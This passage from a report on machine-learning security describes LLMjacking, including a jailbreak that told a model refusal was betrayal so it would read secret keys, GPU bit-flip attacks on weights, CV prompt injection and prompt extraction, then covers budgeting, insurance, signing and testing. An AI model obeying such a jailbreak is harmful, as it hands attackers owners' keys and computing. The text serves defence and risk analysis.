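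Symantec calls this LLMjacking. The owner pays for the computing, while the attackers stay anonymous and avoid the bans that a commercial provider would impose. They got in because the server had no password, as Schneier would predict. But they also expected models to refuse, so they included a jailbreak. It described reading secret keys as routine development work and told the model that it was a devoted companion and that any refusal would be a betrayal. The plan therefore needed both an open server and a model that the jailbreak would work on. The owner can block the attack much more easily by securing the server, since a password is easy to add and nobody knows how to train a model that resists every jailbreak.

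### A memory fault that changes a weight

A bit-flip attack uses a flaw in the hardware to damage the model. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in rows of cells. In the Rowhammer effect, a program that reads one row over and over can disturb the charge in nearby rows and change a 0 to a 1.

The harm depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction m. The size of the weight is normally

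2^(E − 15) × (1 + m/1024).

A weight of 0.02 has E = 9, which is 01001 in binary. If the first bit of E flips to 1, E becomes 25 and the weight grows by a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536, to about 1,311. If the last bit of the fraction flips instead, the weight changes by only about 0.000015. A weight of 1,311 among thousands of weights near 0.02 dominates every sum it enters, so the layers that follow receive numbers that have little to do with the picture.

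Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out this attack on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics processor (GPU) that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU. The attacker first searched his own share of the memory for cells that would flip, then released the piece that contained one. The memory manager assigned that piece to the next program that requested memory, the victim's image classifier. The attacker still held the neighbouring rows and hammered them.

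The team found only eight such cells in the four memory banks it searched, and tried four of them on five classifiers. Two of the four flipped the top bit of a weight's exponent. A single flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a common image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08% or 0.02%, depending on the cell. The test has 1,000 classes, so guessing would score 0.1%. The other two cells flipped a bit in the fraction and made almost no difference. These figures are the worst damage in 50 attempts, each with the weights in a different position. With one of the effective cells, eight attempts were enough on average to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy, and all 50 took about half an hour.

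The attack needed a shared processor with error correction switched off. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data so that the hardware can repair any single flipped bit. NVIDIA recommended switching error correction on, which slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the team's tests. The researchers found no flips on a laptop processor or on the A100, a data-centre chip with a different kind of memory.

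Error correction is no longer enough. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hammer the important rows harder than the decoy rows that distract the chip's built-in protection. On four NVIDIA workstation processors, this produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the first attack. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block. The hardware can detect two flips but cannot repair them, which crashed an A6000 with error correction enabled about once an hour. Three flips can go undetected. The team also showed that an ordinary user could gain full control of the machine despite error correction, partly because the processor kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting the damage.

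An attacker with full control of a machine can copy or replace the weights, so he no longer needs to choose which bits to flip. A bit-flip attack that gains this control is an ordinary intrusion by an unusual route. Many of the defences are ordinary too, such as not sharing a processor with strangers. The owner can also check the weights in memory against a stored fingerprint of the correct file. This check does not protect against adversarial examples, which leave the weights unchanged. So far both attacks have been shown only in the laboratory, and neither team found flips in the type of memory that large data-centre processors use.

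### Criminals who guess

Spammers were attacking machine-learning models before researchers named the practice, but there is little sign that they calculate gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm from AI systems, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's working detector of phishing pages, which imitate sites such as banks to collect passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 samples, which were left to human experts. The vast majority looked unlike anything in its training data. In a smaller group the researchers examined closely, the phishers had used tricks known for decades.

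This sample could easily miss the most skilled attackers, because the experts saw only the pages that the detector was unsure about. A good gradient attack can make a model confidently wrong, as it did with Goodfellow's digit classifier, so a phishing page made that way would probably have passed without anyone looking at it. The researchers ended their conference slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and admitted that they could not yet prove the answer.

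Still, attackers have good reasons to guess. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, each combining models with other methods. The first layers stop bulk attempts, including attempts to probe the system with many queries, and few posts reach the deep networks at the bottom. The final decision draws on several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer cannot tell which layer caught him, let alone calculate its gradient.

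Criminals also have to consider their own time. In a 2021 contest, teams altered phishing pages to get past detectors that they could only query. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, but a criminal might well prefer the method that finished sooner, even though it took more queries.

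Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in 2022. In his view, calculating an adversarial example takes less work than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common feature for defenders to recognise. Sophos already faced plenty of other attacks that got past its detectors, and he asked why it should prioritise adversarial examples.

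*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that watch network traffic for break-ins. An outsider usually can't query such a system or see its weights, so the most practical attack is to make blind changes and hope they work. But the paper cites the 2022 study as evidence that real intruders don't use gradients, and adds no new cases. Berlin's argument may also be weakening, since attackers now use AI to write their tools. If the engineering becomes easier, more of them may try mathematical attacks.

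Criminals can make a lot of money by tampering with the device that supplies a model's input. MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, keeps a public register of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. In one case, two people in China got past the face check of a government tax system from 2018 onwards. They bought photographs and identity details, turned the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and used modified phones to send the app these videos instead of the camera's picture. ATLAS puts the proceeds at $77 million, but press reports gave a similar sum as the face value of the false invoices the pair issued, so they probably earned much less.

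In another case, a man from New Jersey filed at least 180 false claims for California unemployment benefits in 2020 and 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. ID.me, the company that checked applicants' identities, compared the photograph on each driving licence with a selfie. He obtained fake licences that combined stolen names with pictures of himself in wigs, and wore the matching wig for each selfie.

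ATLAS lists both frauds as attacks on AI systems, but in the unemployment fraud the face-matching model was right that the selfie and the licence showed the same man. The check on the licence failed. In the Chinese case, the model did accept an animated photograph as a live person, but the fraud also depended on phones that let a video replace the camera feed. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that adversarial examples are only one of the methods open to attackers.

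What an attacker targets depends mostly on what he wants. An attacker who wants to get spam, a phishing page or a false claim past a model has to fool it, but one who wants passwords, computing time or a customer database can usually get them more easily through the software. Schneier's argument fits the second kind of attacker well, but he underestimates the first, who rarely needs to break into anything.

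### What practitioners report

Surveys could in principle show how common each kind of attack is. The three best suited to the question differ greatly in size and method:

| Study | Method | Sample | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2020 | Interviews | 28 organisations in 11 industries | Whether they were prepared |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | Anonymous questionnaire with 32 questions | 139 practitioners from at least 26 countries | Incidents and concerns |
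| Kakkad and colleagues, 2026 | Ten-minute online survey, paid $5 | 12 professionals | Attitudes and training |

Most of the people Microsoft interviewed did not know how to respond to an attack on a model, and poisoning worried them most. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, note that only six of the 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to making their models robust. In a 2021 conference talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft cited a recent survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said that they were not equipped to protect their models. If he meant his own company's interviews, that figure represents 25 of the 28 organisations. The figure measures how prepared organisations were, not how often anyone attacked them.

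*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 people, of whom 24 (17.3%) said that someone or something had got around one of their AI systems. Only five (3.6% of all respondents) described attacks on the machine learning itself. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

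Two of the five reports involved self-driving cars that had misread images, and the respondents themselves doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. In the third, job seekers flooded a system with applications to see what worked. The other two were cases of poisoning. One description was vague. In the other case, a partner company's employees, who were labelling training data, feared that the model would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the work. That leaves three reports of apparently deliberate attacks, or about 2% of the sample.

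The true figure could be higher or lower, because the sample was not random. Grosse's team recruited people mainly through personal contacts and direct messages in online communities. Up to a quarter were academics without industry experience, who had less chance of seeing an attack. The researchers also asked about a threat they had invented, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some considered it highly relevant, so answers about how much people worry include some guesswork.

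*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with a background in security worried more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The team recruited some of its 12 respondents at a conference in 2023, so at least some of the evidence is older than the publication date suggests. Three of the six statistical tests passed the usual threshold of 0.05, but only one, for a background in privacy, passes the stricter threshold of about 0.008 that is more appropriate for six tests. The paper states that about 95% of the participants had worked with machine-learning algorithms, which is impossible with 12 people. The study is weak evidence about the industry as a whole, and it doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

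### Why nobody has a reliable count

A successful evasion often looks like an ordinary mistake. When a spam filter lets a message through, the log records a valid email with a low score, whether the sender planned it or was lucky. A data thief, by contrast, may leave traces of a break-in, and data-protection laws often require companies to report stolen personal records. A company whose filter has been fooled may have no such duty and good reasons to keep quiet.

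Victims may also not recognise an attack on machine learning as one. One of Grosse's respondents wrote that users had tried different comments to learn what would trigger the company's spam and abuse filters, and had shared the results with others. This is evasion by trial and error, but the respondent mentioned it only in answer to a later question about membership inference, so it is not among the five cases.

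Public registers have the same gaps, because they can list only what someone has made public. They can also make attacks look more common than they are by mixing them with demonstrations, though ATLAS labels each of its cases as an incident or an exercise. Its exercises include a 2019 demonstration in which researchers got known malware past Cylance, an antivirus program based on machine learning, by adding text from a computer game that the program treated as safe. The good-word attack uses the same method against spam filters. The demonstration showed that a commercial product had this weakness, but not that criminals were exploiting it.

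Other writers are less careful about what they count as a real attack. Schneier included Tesla among the companies whose production systems had been attacked, although the well-known Tesla cases from those years were demonstrations by researchers. Google's photo software once gave two Black people an offensive label, which Raff and colleagues describe as an attack, but the software had failed on a user's ordinary pictures and nobody had tried to fool it.

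Figures from security vendors tend to run high for other reasons too. Vendors often count attempts, which far outnumber successes. The 127,000 requests to Symantec's decoy were mostly probes and came to only a handful per address, and the total doesn't show how many real servers the same people broke into. Broad definitions also raise the figures. A vendor could truthfully report from Grosse's survey that one practitioner in six had seen someone or something get around an AI system, when only one in 28 described an attack on machine learning. Vendors also see mainly their own customers, who may have bought protection because they had already had trouble, and vendors sell more when the threat looks large.

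Forecasts can be just as unreliable. In 2020 the research and consulting company Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. Apruzzese's team searched the AI Incident Database in 2022 and found no real incidents involving adversarial examples. The search covered only one of Gartner's three categories, and many attacks never become public, but if nearly a third of all cyberattacks had been of these kinds, there would probably be more public evidence of them.

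## How much should an organisation spend on defending its models?

An organisation has to budget for defending its models without knowing how often anyone will attack them. It can expect most of the cost to recur, because it has to test each mitigation again whenever the model, its data or the attackers' methods change. A patch for a software bug, by contrast, lasts until somebody changes the code.

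*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) describes companies that retrain a model continuously on new data, so a weakness can disappear from one version and another can appear in the next. It also describes companies that adapt one central model separately for many devices, where a mitigation that works on one copy may fail on another. Suppose testing a model takes an engineer two days. A company that retrains twice a year then needs four days of testing a year, while one that retrains weekly needs 104, nearly half a working year. If a test reveals a new weakness, repairing it may require expensive retraining, which can also make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

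### What the money buys

Much of the published evidence on defences gives the effort or the side effects rather than a price:

| Item | What the organisation does | Published measure of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Attacks its own model before release and after each change | Test programs such as AutoAttack are free, but the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran against language-model defences drew more than 500 people |
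| Data checks | Verifies where training examples came from | A strict fingerprint check would have discarded close to half of LAION-400M |
| Monitoring | Logs queries and has people review unusual ones | One phishing detector passed 9,000 uncertain samples to human experts in a month |
| Retraining | Trains on attacked inputs, then tests accuracy again | Each step of adversarial training takes about nine times the usual computing |
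| Access control | Restricts who can reach the weights, the data and the model's tools | Anthropic added more than 100 controls for its ASL-3 standard |
| Staff | Employs people to do all of this | 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked on security or related tasks |

Some of this work can be priced under a few assumptions. If an expert needs five minutes for each uncertain sample, 9,000 samples take 750 hours, which is a month's work for about five people. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues needed more than 10²¹ operations to train. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 2,800 hours, which would cost about $5,600 at a rent of $2 an hour. People therefore probably cost more than computing for a small model, but computing can cost more for a large one. RAND put the training cost of GPT-4 at $78 million, and nine times that is about $700 million, which is a strong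 reason to confine hardening to a short final stage of training.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, treated security as an investment with diminishing returns. They had assets such as customer lists in mind, but noted that the method could apply to others. The organisation chooses the spending z that minimises

S(z)L + z.

L is the loss from a successful attack, and S(z) is the chance of suffering it after spending z. (Gordon and Loeb separate the chance of an attack from the chance that it succeeds; S combines the two here.)

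Suppose a lender would lose $10 million if criminals managed to fool its fraud detector on a large scale, and that the chance of this in a given year is

S(z) = 0.2/(1 + z/100,000).

In an illustrative example, an organisation that spends nothing on defending its models has a 20% chance of losing $10 million, so its expected loss is $2 million. Spending $100,000 halves that chance to 10%, but a second $100,000 lowers it only to 6.7%.

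The lender should keep spending until one more dollar saves only one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative of S(z)L + z to zero gives

(1 + z/100,000)² = 0.2 × 10,000,000/100,000 = 20.

The best amount to spend is therefore 100,000 × (√20 − 1), or about $347,000, which lowers the chance of the loss to 4.5%. Spending more would lower the chance further but cost more than it saved.

The lender spends about 17% of its original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of S, the best spend never exceeds 37% of that loss. People often quote this as a general rule, but Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives an example where the best spend can reach 50%.

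Gordon and Loeb also assume that enough spending can bring the chance of a loss as close to zero as the organisation likes. This is doubtful for machine learning, where attacks still fool even the best hardened image classifiers on about a quarter of pictures. Suppose instead that 5 of the 20 percentage points are a floor that no spending removes:

S(z) = 0.05 + 0.15/(1 + z/100,000).

The same calculation now gives (1 + z/100,000)² = 15. The best amount to spend falls to about $287,000, and the chance of the loss stays near 8.9%. The lender spends less because prevention can now reduce less of its expected loss, and $500,000 of that loss remains whatever preventive steps it takes.

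It can still reduce L. The lender could cap the amount that the fraud detector may approve without a person's agreement, for example. If this halved the loss to $5 million, the figures would change again:

| Case | Best spend on prevention | Chance of the loss | Expected loss plus spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor, loss of $10 million | $347,000 | 4.5% | $794,000 |
| Floor of 5%, loss of $10 million | $287,000 | 8.9% | $1,175,000 |
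| Floor of 5%, loss of $5 million | $174,000 | 10.5% | $698,000 |

Criminals succeed more often in the last row than in the second, yet the lender is $477,000 a year better off, minus whatever the cap costs in delays and staff. Some of the budget should therefore go to limiting the harm from a fooled or copied model. For instance, an owner who keeps confidential records out of the training data loses less when somebody extracts the model.

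In *Hacking AI*, Lohn (2020) reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. He expected new defences for models to give only a short-term advantage, and recommended redundant components and human oversight. For example, a car that misreads a stop sign may still stop if its radar detects crossing traffic.

Another of Gordon and Loeb's results supports the same conclusion, because it shows that an organisation may do better to protect moderately vulnerable assets than its most vulnerable ones. Their second family of functions gives the chance of a loss after spending z dollars as S(z) = v^(1 + z/100,000), where v is the chance with no spending. If v is 0.5, the first $100,000 lowers the chance to 0.25 and saves the lender $2.5 million in expected loss. If v is 0.99, the same money lowers it only to about 0.98 and saves $99,000, which is less than the amount spent. A language model whose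 defences nearly always fail against adapted attacks resembles the second case, and its owner would probably get more for the money by restricting the model's tools.

### Where the calculation is weak

The lender can only guess at L, but it can still set a useful budget because expected cost changes slowly near the best spend. With the 5% floor, a lender that expected a loss of $2.5 million would spend about $94,000, and one that expected a loss of $40 million would spend about $675,000. If the true loss is $10 million, either mistake raises the expected cost by about $194,000, or 16%, which is still much better than having no budget. The shape of S is harder to guess, since it depends on how much protection each dollar buys against attackers whose successes often look like ordinary mistakes.

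The calculation also covers a single period with a fixed threat, but attackers adapt. Suppose a defence works as planned for six months, then attackers find a way round it and the chance of a loss returns to 20%. The money then buys half as much protection, and the best spend falls from $287,000 to $174,000. This is an argument against large one-off purchases. If the lender can restore the protection by testing and adjusting the defence every few months, it should include the cost of that work in z from the start.

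Some attackers respond to a defence by choosing another target. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) builds on an earlier extension of the Gordon-Loeb model in which spending lowers both the chance of an attack and the chance that it succeeds. That assumption fits spammers and fraudsters, who can choose among many victims, better than it fits a rival who wants one particular company's model.

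Outsiders may also bear part of the harm. If a successful fraud cost the lender $10 million and cost the people whose identities the criminals used another $10 million, the best amount to spend on defence, counting both losses, would be about $448,000. The lender would still spend $287,000 unless a law, a contract or the threat of lawsuits made it take those people's losses into account. Kanai and Matsuura cite research that finds such underinvestment in security generally.

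Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because they assume that the organisation cares only about its average loss. A small lender that would go bankrupt after losing $10 million should spend more than their formula gives, and so should the maker of a robot that could kill someone.

### What the attack costs

Many attackers spend little on computing. Using a processor that Google offers for free, Lohn made a common image classifier label a photograph of a Georgetown University building as a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. Researchers have also put a harmful backdoor into a coding model for less than $100 and recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models for less than $20. Defence costs much more, partly because a defender has to guard against many attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works.

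However, these prices leave out most of what a crime requires. The criminal also has to spend time on failed attempts, open accounts, turn the result into money and avoid arrest. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, notes that a defence should raise the attacker's costs as much as possible while costing the defender as little as possible. Suppose that each attempt at a fraud costs $10 in time and accounts, and that a success brings in $500. The fraud is profitable if more than 2% of attempts succeed, so a mitigation that cuts the success rate from 10% to 1% makes it unprofitable. But if the attacker automates the work and each attempt costs only $1, a 1% success rate is profitable again.

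### What organisations report spending

Surveys from 2026 show more about spending priorities than amounts, and most of their sponsors sell security products or advice. Thales, which sells data-protection products, surveyed 3,120 people in 20 countries. Help Net Security's *AI risk moves into the security budget spotlight* reports that 30% had a dedicated budget for AI security, up from 20% a year earlier, but these figures don't show how large the budgets were.

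The consulting company PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries. Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026) reports that half of the security and technology executives ranked attacks on AI systems among their five largest gaps in preparedness, and that 84% of the security and finance leaders expected cyber budgets to grow. DNSFilter, which sells web filtering, found that 40.3% of its respondents would put their next security dollar into AI security and governance, compared with 25.5% for cloud security. But Help Net Security's *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (2026) shows that DNSFilter's survey was mainly about employees who connect unapproved AI tools to company data, a different problem from attacks on a company's own models.

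Other evidence suggests that the extra money is scarce. Chris Schueler, who runs the security-services company Cyderes, said he had asked every security chief he met over three months about new money for securing AI, and "not one" had received any (Alspach, 2026, *‘Not One’ CISO Has Disclosed Getting More Budget To Secure AI*). The research company IANS found that AI dominated new spending while overall security budgets stayed flat (Muncaster, 2026, *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*). The security company Exabeam commissioned a survey of 750 decision-makers, who named AI as both the main reason for larger budgets and the first thing they would cut (Tarre, 2026, *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list*).

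"Spending on AI" in such surveys can also mean buying AI tools to defend an organisation's other systems. EY, another consulting company, expects that within two years 48% of security leaders will devote at least a quarter of their budget to AI, up from 9%. These figures cover AI used for cybersecurity, so they don't show how much anyone spends on protecting models.

Two broader surveys asked whether organisations take any steps to secure AI. *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, a UK government survey, found that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that only 24% of these had security measures to manage its risks. The World Economic Forum's *The trends reshaping cybersecurity*, part of a report produced with the consulting company Accenture, found that 64% of organisations assessed the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% in 2025. The surveys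 used different samples and questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Among the Forum's respondents, 24% assessed tools only once, which would miss any weakness that appeared with a later version.

Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that security spending averaged 0.75% of revenue in the 2026 benchmark of RH-ISAC, a security group for retailers and hotels. At that rate, a company with revenue of $1 billion would spend $7.5 million on all its security, and the $287,000 in the worked example would be about 4% of that. A company with revenue of $20 million would spend only $150,000 on all its security.

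### Basics first, or a separate budget?

The small company in this example should almost certainly start with ordinary security. Two-factor authentication protects its email, customer records and any model it has, while hardening a classifier protects only the classifier. Many small companies have not finished this ordinary security work. In the same UK government survey, only 43% of micro businesses required two-factor authentication, and the share of small businesses that carried out security risk assessments fell from 48% to 41%.

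Larger organisations also rely mostly on what they already have. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu surveyed more than 300 security professionals and found that they most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes, and least often with products made specifically for AI security. Zeltser reports in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* that respondents worried most about the text an AI agent reads while it works and the credentials it acts with, yet these were among the assets least likely to have controls of their own.

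Musser and colleagues recommend extending existing security processes to cover AI, but warn organisations not to let the many easily exploited flaws in ordinary software distract them from attacks on models. Erin Kenneally goes further, claiming that standard security controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents, as Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. She has a commercial interest in the claim because her company, DLTASKOP, collects evidence that insurers can use to price AI risk. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as an incident, since firewalls cannot stop failures such as a chatbot inventing facts.

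A company that only uses a supplier's chatbot or spam filter cannot retrain the model and usually has little reason for a separate budget for defending it. It can restrict what the product can access and ask the supplier how it tests new versions. The case is strong for companies that let strangers submit inputs to a model and lose money when it is wrong, such as lenders, identity checkers and email providers. It is also strong for those that train models on data from outsiders, sell a valuable model's answers, or give agents the power to pay, delete or send. These companies have to repeat tests that ordinary security teams don't run, and under a general budget those tests can easily end up with nobody responsible for them. One in eight of Zeltser's respondents said their organisation had not yet decided who was accountable for AI security. Exabeam's survey suggests that a separate budget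 is easier to cut, though, so it helps to tie the money to the release of each new version.

### What insurance covers

Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a certain premium. It does not lower the expected loss, and the premium also has to cover the insurer's costs and profit. Insurance is most valuable when a single loss could ruin the company, the case that Gordon and Loeb leave out.

Insurance terms for AI changed quickly in 2026. A general liability policy pays when a business injures people, damages property or defames someone. In January, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it but doesn't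 mean the insurer has done so. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a person who helped write Verisk's forms said he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The insurer Berkley introduced a broader, "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

Verisk's definition of generative AI covers any model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That plainly includes chatbots. An insurer might argue that it also includes spam filters, because a filter's verdict is a "response", but National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* points out that courts read ambiguous exclusions against the insurer.

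Theft of weights is more a matter for cyber insurance. AI exclusions were not yet common in cyber policies in December 2026, according to the law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). Typical policies cover unauthorised access, such as an intruder copying the weights file, as well as malicious code and attacks that make a service unavailable. They may not cover fraud by someone who sends a misleading application through the public website, because he has not broken into anything. Kovrr's *Does Cyber Insurance Cover AI Incidents?* (2026) reports that some insurers cap cover for AI losses at close to a tenth of the policy's total limit. With that cap, a $5 million policy would pay about $500,000 towards the lender's $10 million loss.

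Some insurers now explicitly cover AI risks. AXA XL offers an addition to its cyber policy that covers data poisoning for companies building their own generative models (Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*). Cowbell plans to offer small and medium-sized US businesses a policy from January 2027 that covers LLMjacking and runaway usage charges, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

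Buyers have to check which model such a policy covers. According to Bloomberg Law's article, some policies cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most neural networks. A company that retrains every week should ask whether each new version still counts as the declared model. Underwriters also ask for evaluation results and other records. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains that a company's answers to its insurer can become warranties, which the insurer may later use to deny a claim. A company that tells its insurer it tests every version therefore needs to budget for those tests.

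## What does an organisation do once it treats a model as an asset?

A company that wants to insure its models, or to test every new version, first has to know which models it has, which version of each is running and who is responsible for each one. The answers depend on how the company got the model, as three hypothetical examples illustrate. A developer trains a large language model and sells access to it. A lender downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on its own records to judge whether applicants will repay. A recruiter rents a language model through a supplier's interface to score CVs.

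| Organisation | Main assets | Who owns them | What a loss would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data, records of customers' conversations | The developer owns the weights, but other people have rights in much of the data | A thief can run the model without its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy |
| Lender | The fine-tuned part of the model, loan records, test results | Another company made the base model; the lender owns what it added | Leaked weights may expose applicants' records, and corrupted ones may approve bad loans |
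| Recruiter | Its instructions to the model, CVs, logs, the key to its account | The supplier owns the model and may also keep copies of the logs | A stolen key runs up bills, and leaked CVs harm the candidates |

### An inventory with names in it

The inventory should list each model's version, where its files are, what data went into it, which decisions depend on it and which tools it can use. It should also name an owner, meaning a person with the authority to switch the model off.

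The lender could easily record the base model as its asset when it should record the adapter, a small set of additional weights. Many companies fine-tune a model by training only an adapter and leaving the base model unchanged. A base model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, while an adapter with 40 million takes up 80 megabytes. Anyone can download the base model, so the adapter contains nearly everything the lender would mind losing. An intruder could send it out over a 10-megabit connection in about a minute. A cap on outgoing traffic would therefore give the lender almost no protection, though it works well for a developer with a terabyte of weights.

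The lender will probably also find that the base model came with little information about security. Model cards, the usual form of documentation, describe a model's training, uses and limits. Appel cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than a fifth of the cards had a completed section on risks and limitations. The standard templates have no section on security, and Appel proposes adding one. Until developers provide this information, the lender has to ask them for it or test the model.

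### Threat model and access

The developer has to plan for spies, people who would copy its model by distillation, and its own staff. It also has to decide which of RAND's security levels to aim for. The lender's most likely attackers are applicants who adjust their answers until the model approves them, and employees who could sell approvals. Someone might also tamper with the repayment records the lender uses for retraining. The recruiter should expect candidates to hide instructions in their CVs, and thieves to look for its account key.

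These differences determine who needs access to what. The lender should guard the adapter as closely as the loan records used to train it. The recruiter has no weights to guard, so it should store the account key outside its program's code, set a spending limit and give the model only the tools it needs. It should also keep secrets out of the model's instructions, since outsiders have extracted instructions from other products. At the developer and the lender, nobody who trains a model should be able to put it into use alone.

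### How signing works

A digital signature lets the lender check that the base model it downloaded is the one the developer released. The developer computes the hash of the weights file, a number that serves as the file's fingerprint, and combines it with a private key to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

RSA, a common signing method, can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. If the hash of the weights is 5, the signature is the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 33, which is 14. The lender divides 14³ by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash of its own file. If an intruder had altered the weights so that the hash was 6, the remainder would not match it. To sign the altered file, the intruder would need the private key, which he could calculate here by splitting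 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to split in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

The lender should repeat the check whenever it loads the model, because an intruder might alter the file on the lender's own server. The lender also needs a list of approved versions. The signature on an old version remains valid after someone finds a flaw in that version, so an intruder could put the old file back and pass the check.

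A valid signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since the key's holder signed it. A developer could sign a model with a backdoor, either deliberately or without knowing that someone had poisoned the training data. A signature also doesn't protect a model against adversarial examples.

### A bill of materials for a model

Software companies keep a bill of materials for each program, a list of its components, so that they can quickly find every product that contains a faulty library. A list for a model also has to cover data and weights. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chain of signed records. Each dataset has a record with its hash, source, licence and time of access. The record of a training run points to the datasets and the training code. Further records link that run to the weights it produced, and the weights to the settings and code of the system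 that uses them. If anyone later changes a dataset or a weight, the file no longer matches its record.

The chain is most useful when something has gone wrong. Suppose the lender learns in June that someone doctored a file of repayment records in March. It can follow the links from that file to every version of the model trained on it, and then to every decision made using those versions, rather than having to suspect every version and every decision.

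Safronov and colleagues list detecting data poisoning as an advantage of their design over model cards and the two main formats for software lists, SPDX and CycloneDX. As with the fingerprints for image collections, this works only for changes made after someone has computed the hash. The chain also consists of its signers' statements, so a dishonest company could sign a record naming clean data that it never used. They acknowledge that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure", and that their guarantees assume honest data providers and well-kept signing keys. They leave open how to withdraw the signed records of a component that turns out to be compromised.

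They also suggest hashing only a sample of very large datasets. Suppose an attacker has altered 250 documents and the sample is a random 1% of the dataset's blocks. The check has an 8% chance of missing every altered document if each is in a different block, and a 99% chance if they are all in the same block. Developers can often hash the whole dataset instead. At a gigabyte a second, one machine takes 12 days to hash a petabyte, and a hundred machines take less than three hours.

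### Testing, monitoring and rollback

Signatures and bills of materials don't show how a model behaves, so the owner has to test it by attacking it before release and after every change. The developer can use its own weights to do this. The lender has to repeat the tests after fine-tuning, even if the base model passed, because fine-tuning changes the model. The recruiter can hide instructions in 100 invented CVs and count how many get a higher score. If none do, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, since an attack that works 3% of the time would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. All three should decide what counts as a pass before they see the results, so that pressure to meet a release date doesn't affect the decision.

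The organisation also monitors the model for attacks that its tests missed. If the lender receives 1,000 applications a day and normally approves 300, chance alone would give the daily number of approvals a standard deviation of about 14.5. A day with 360 approvals is about four standard deviations above normal, and somebody should look into it. But this count would not reveal a fraudster who gets five extra loans approved a day. To detect that, the lender would have to look for details repeated across applications, or wait for the loans to go unpaid.

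The recruiter's supplier may change the model, so the recruiter can keep a fixed set of CVs, score them every week and investigate if the scores change. If the supplier allows it, the recruiter should also ask for a particular version by name, so that the model changes only when the recruiter chooses.

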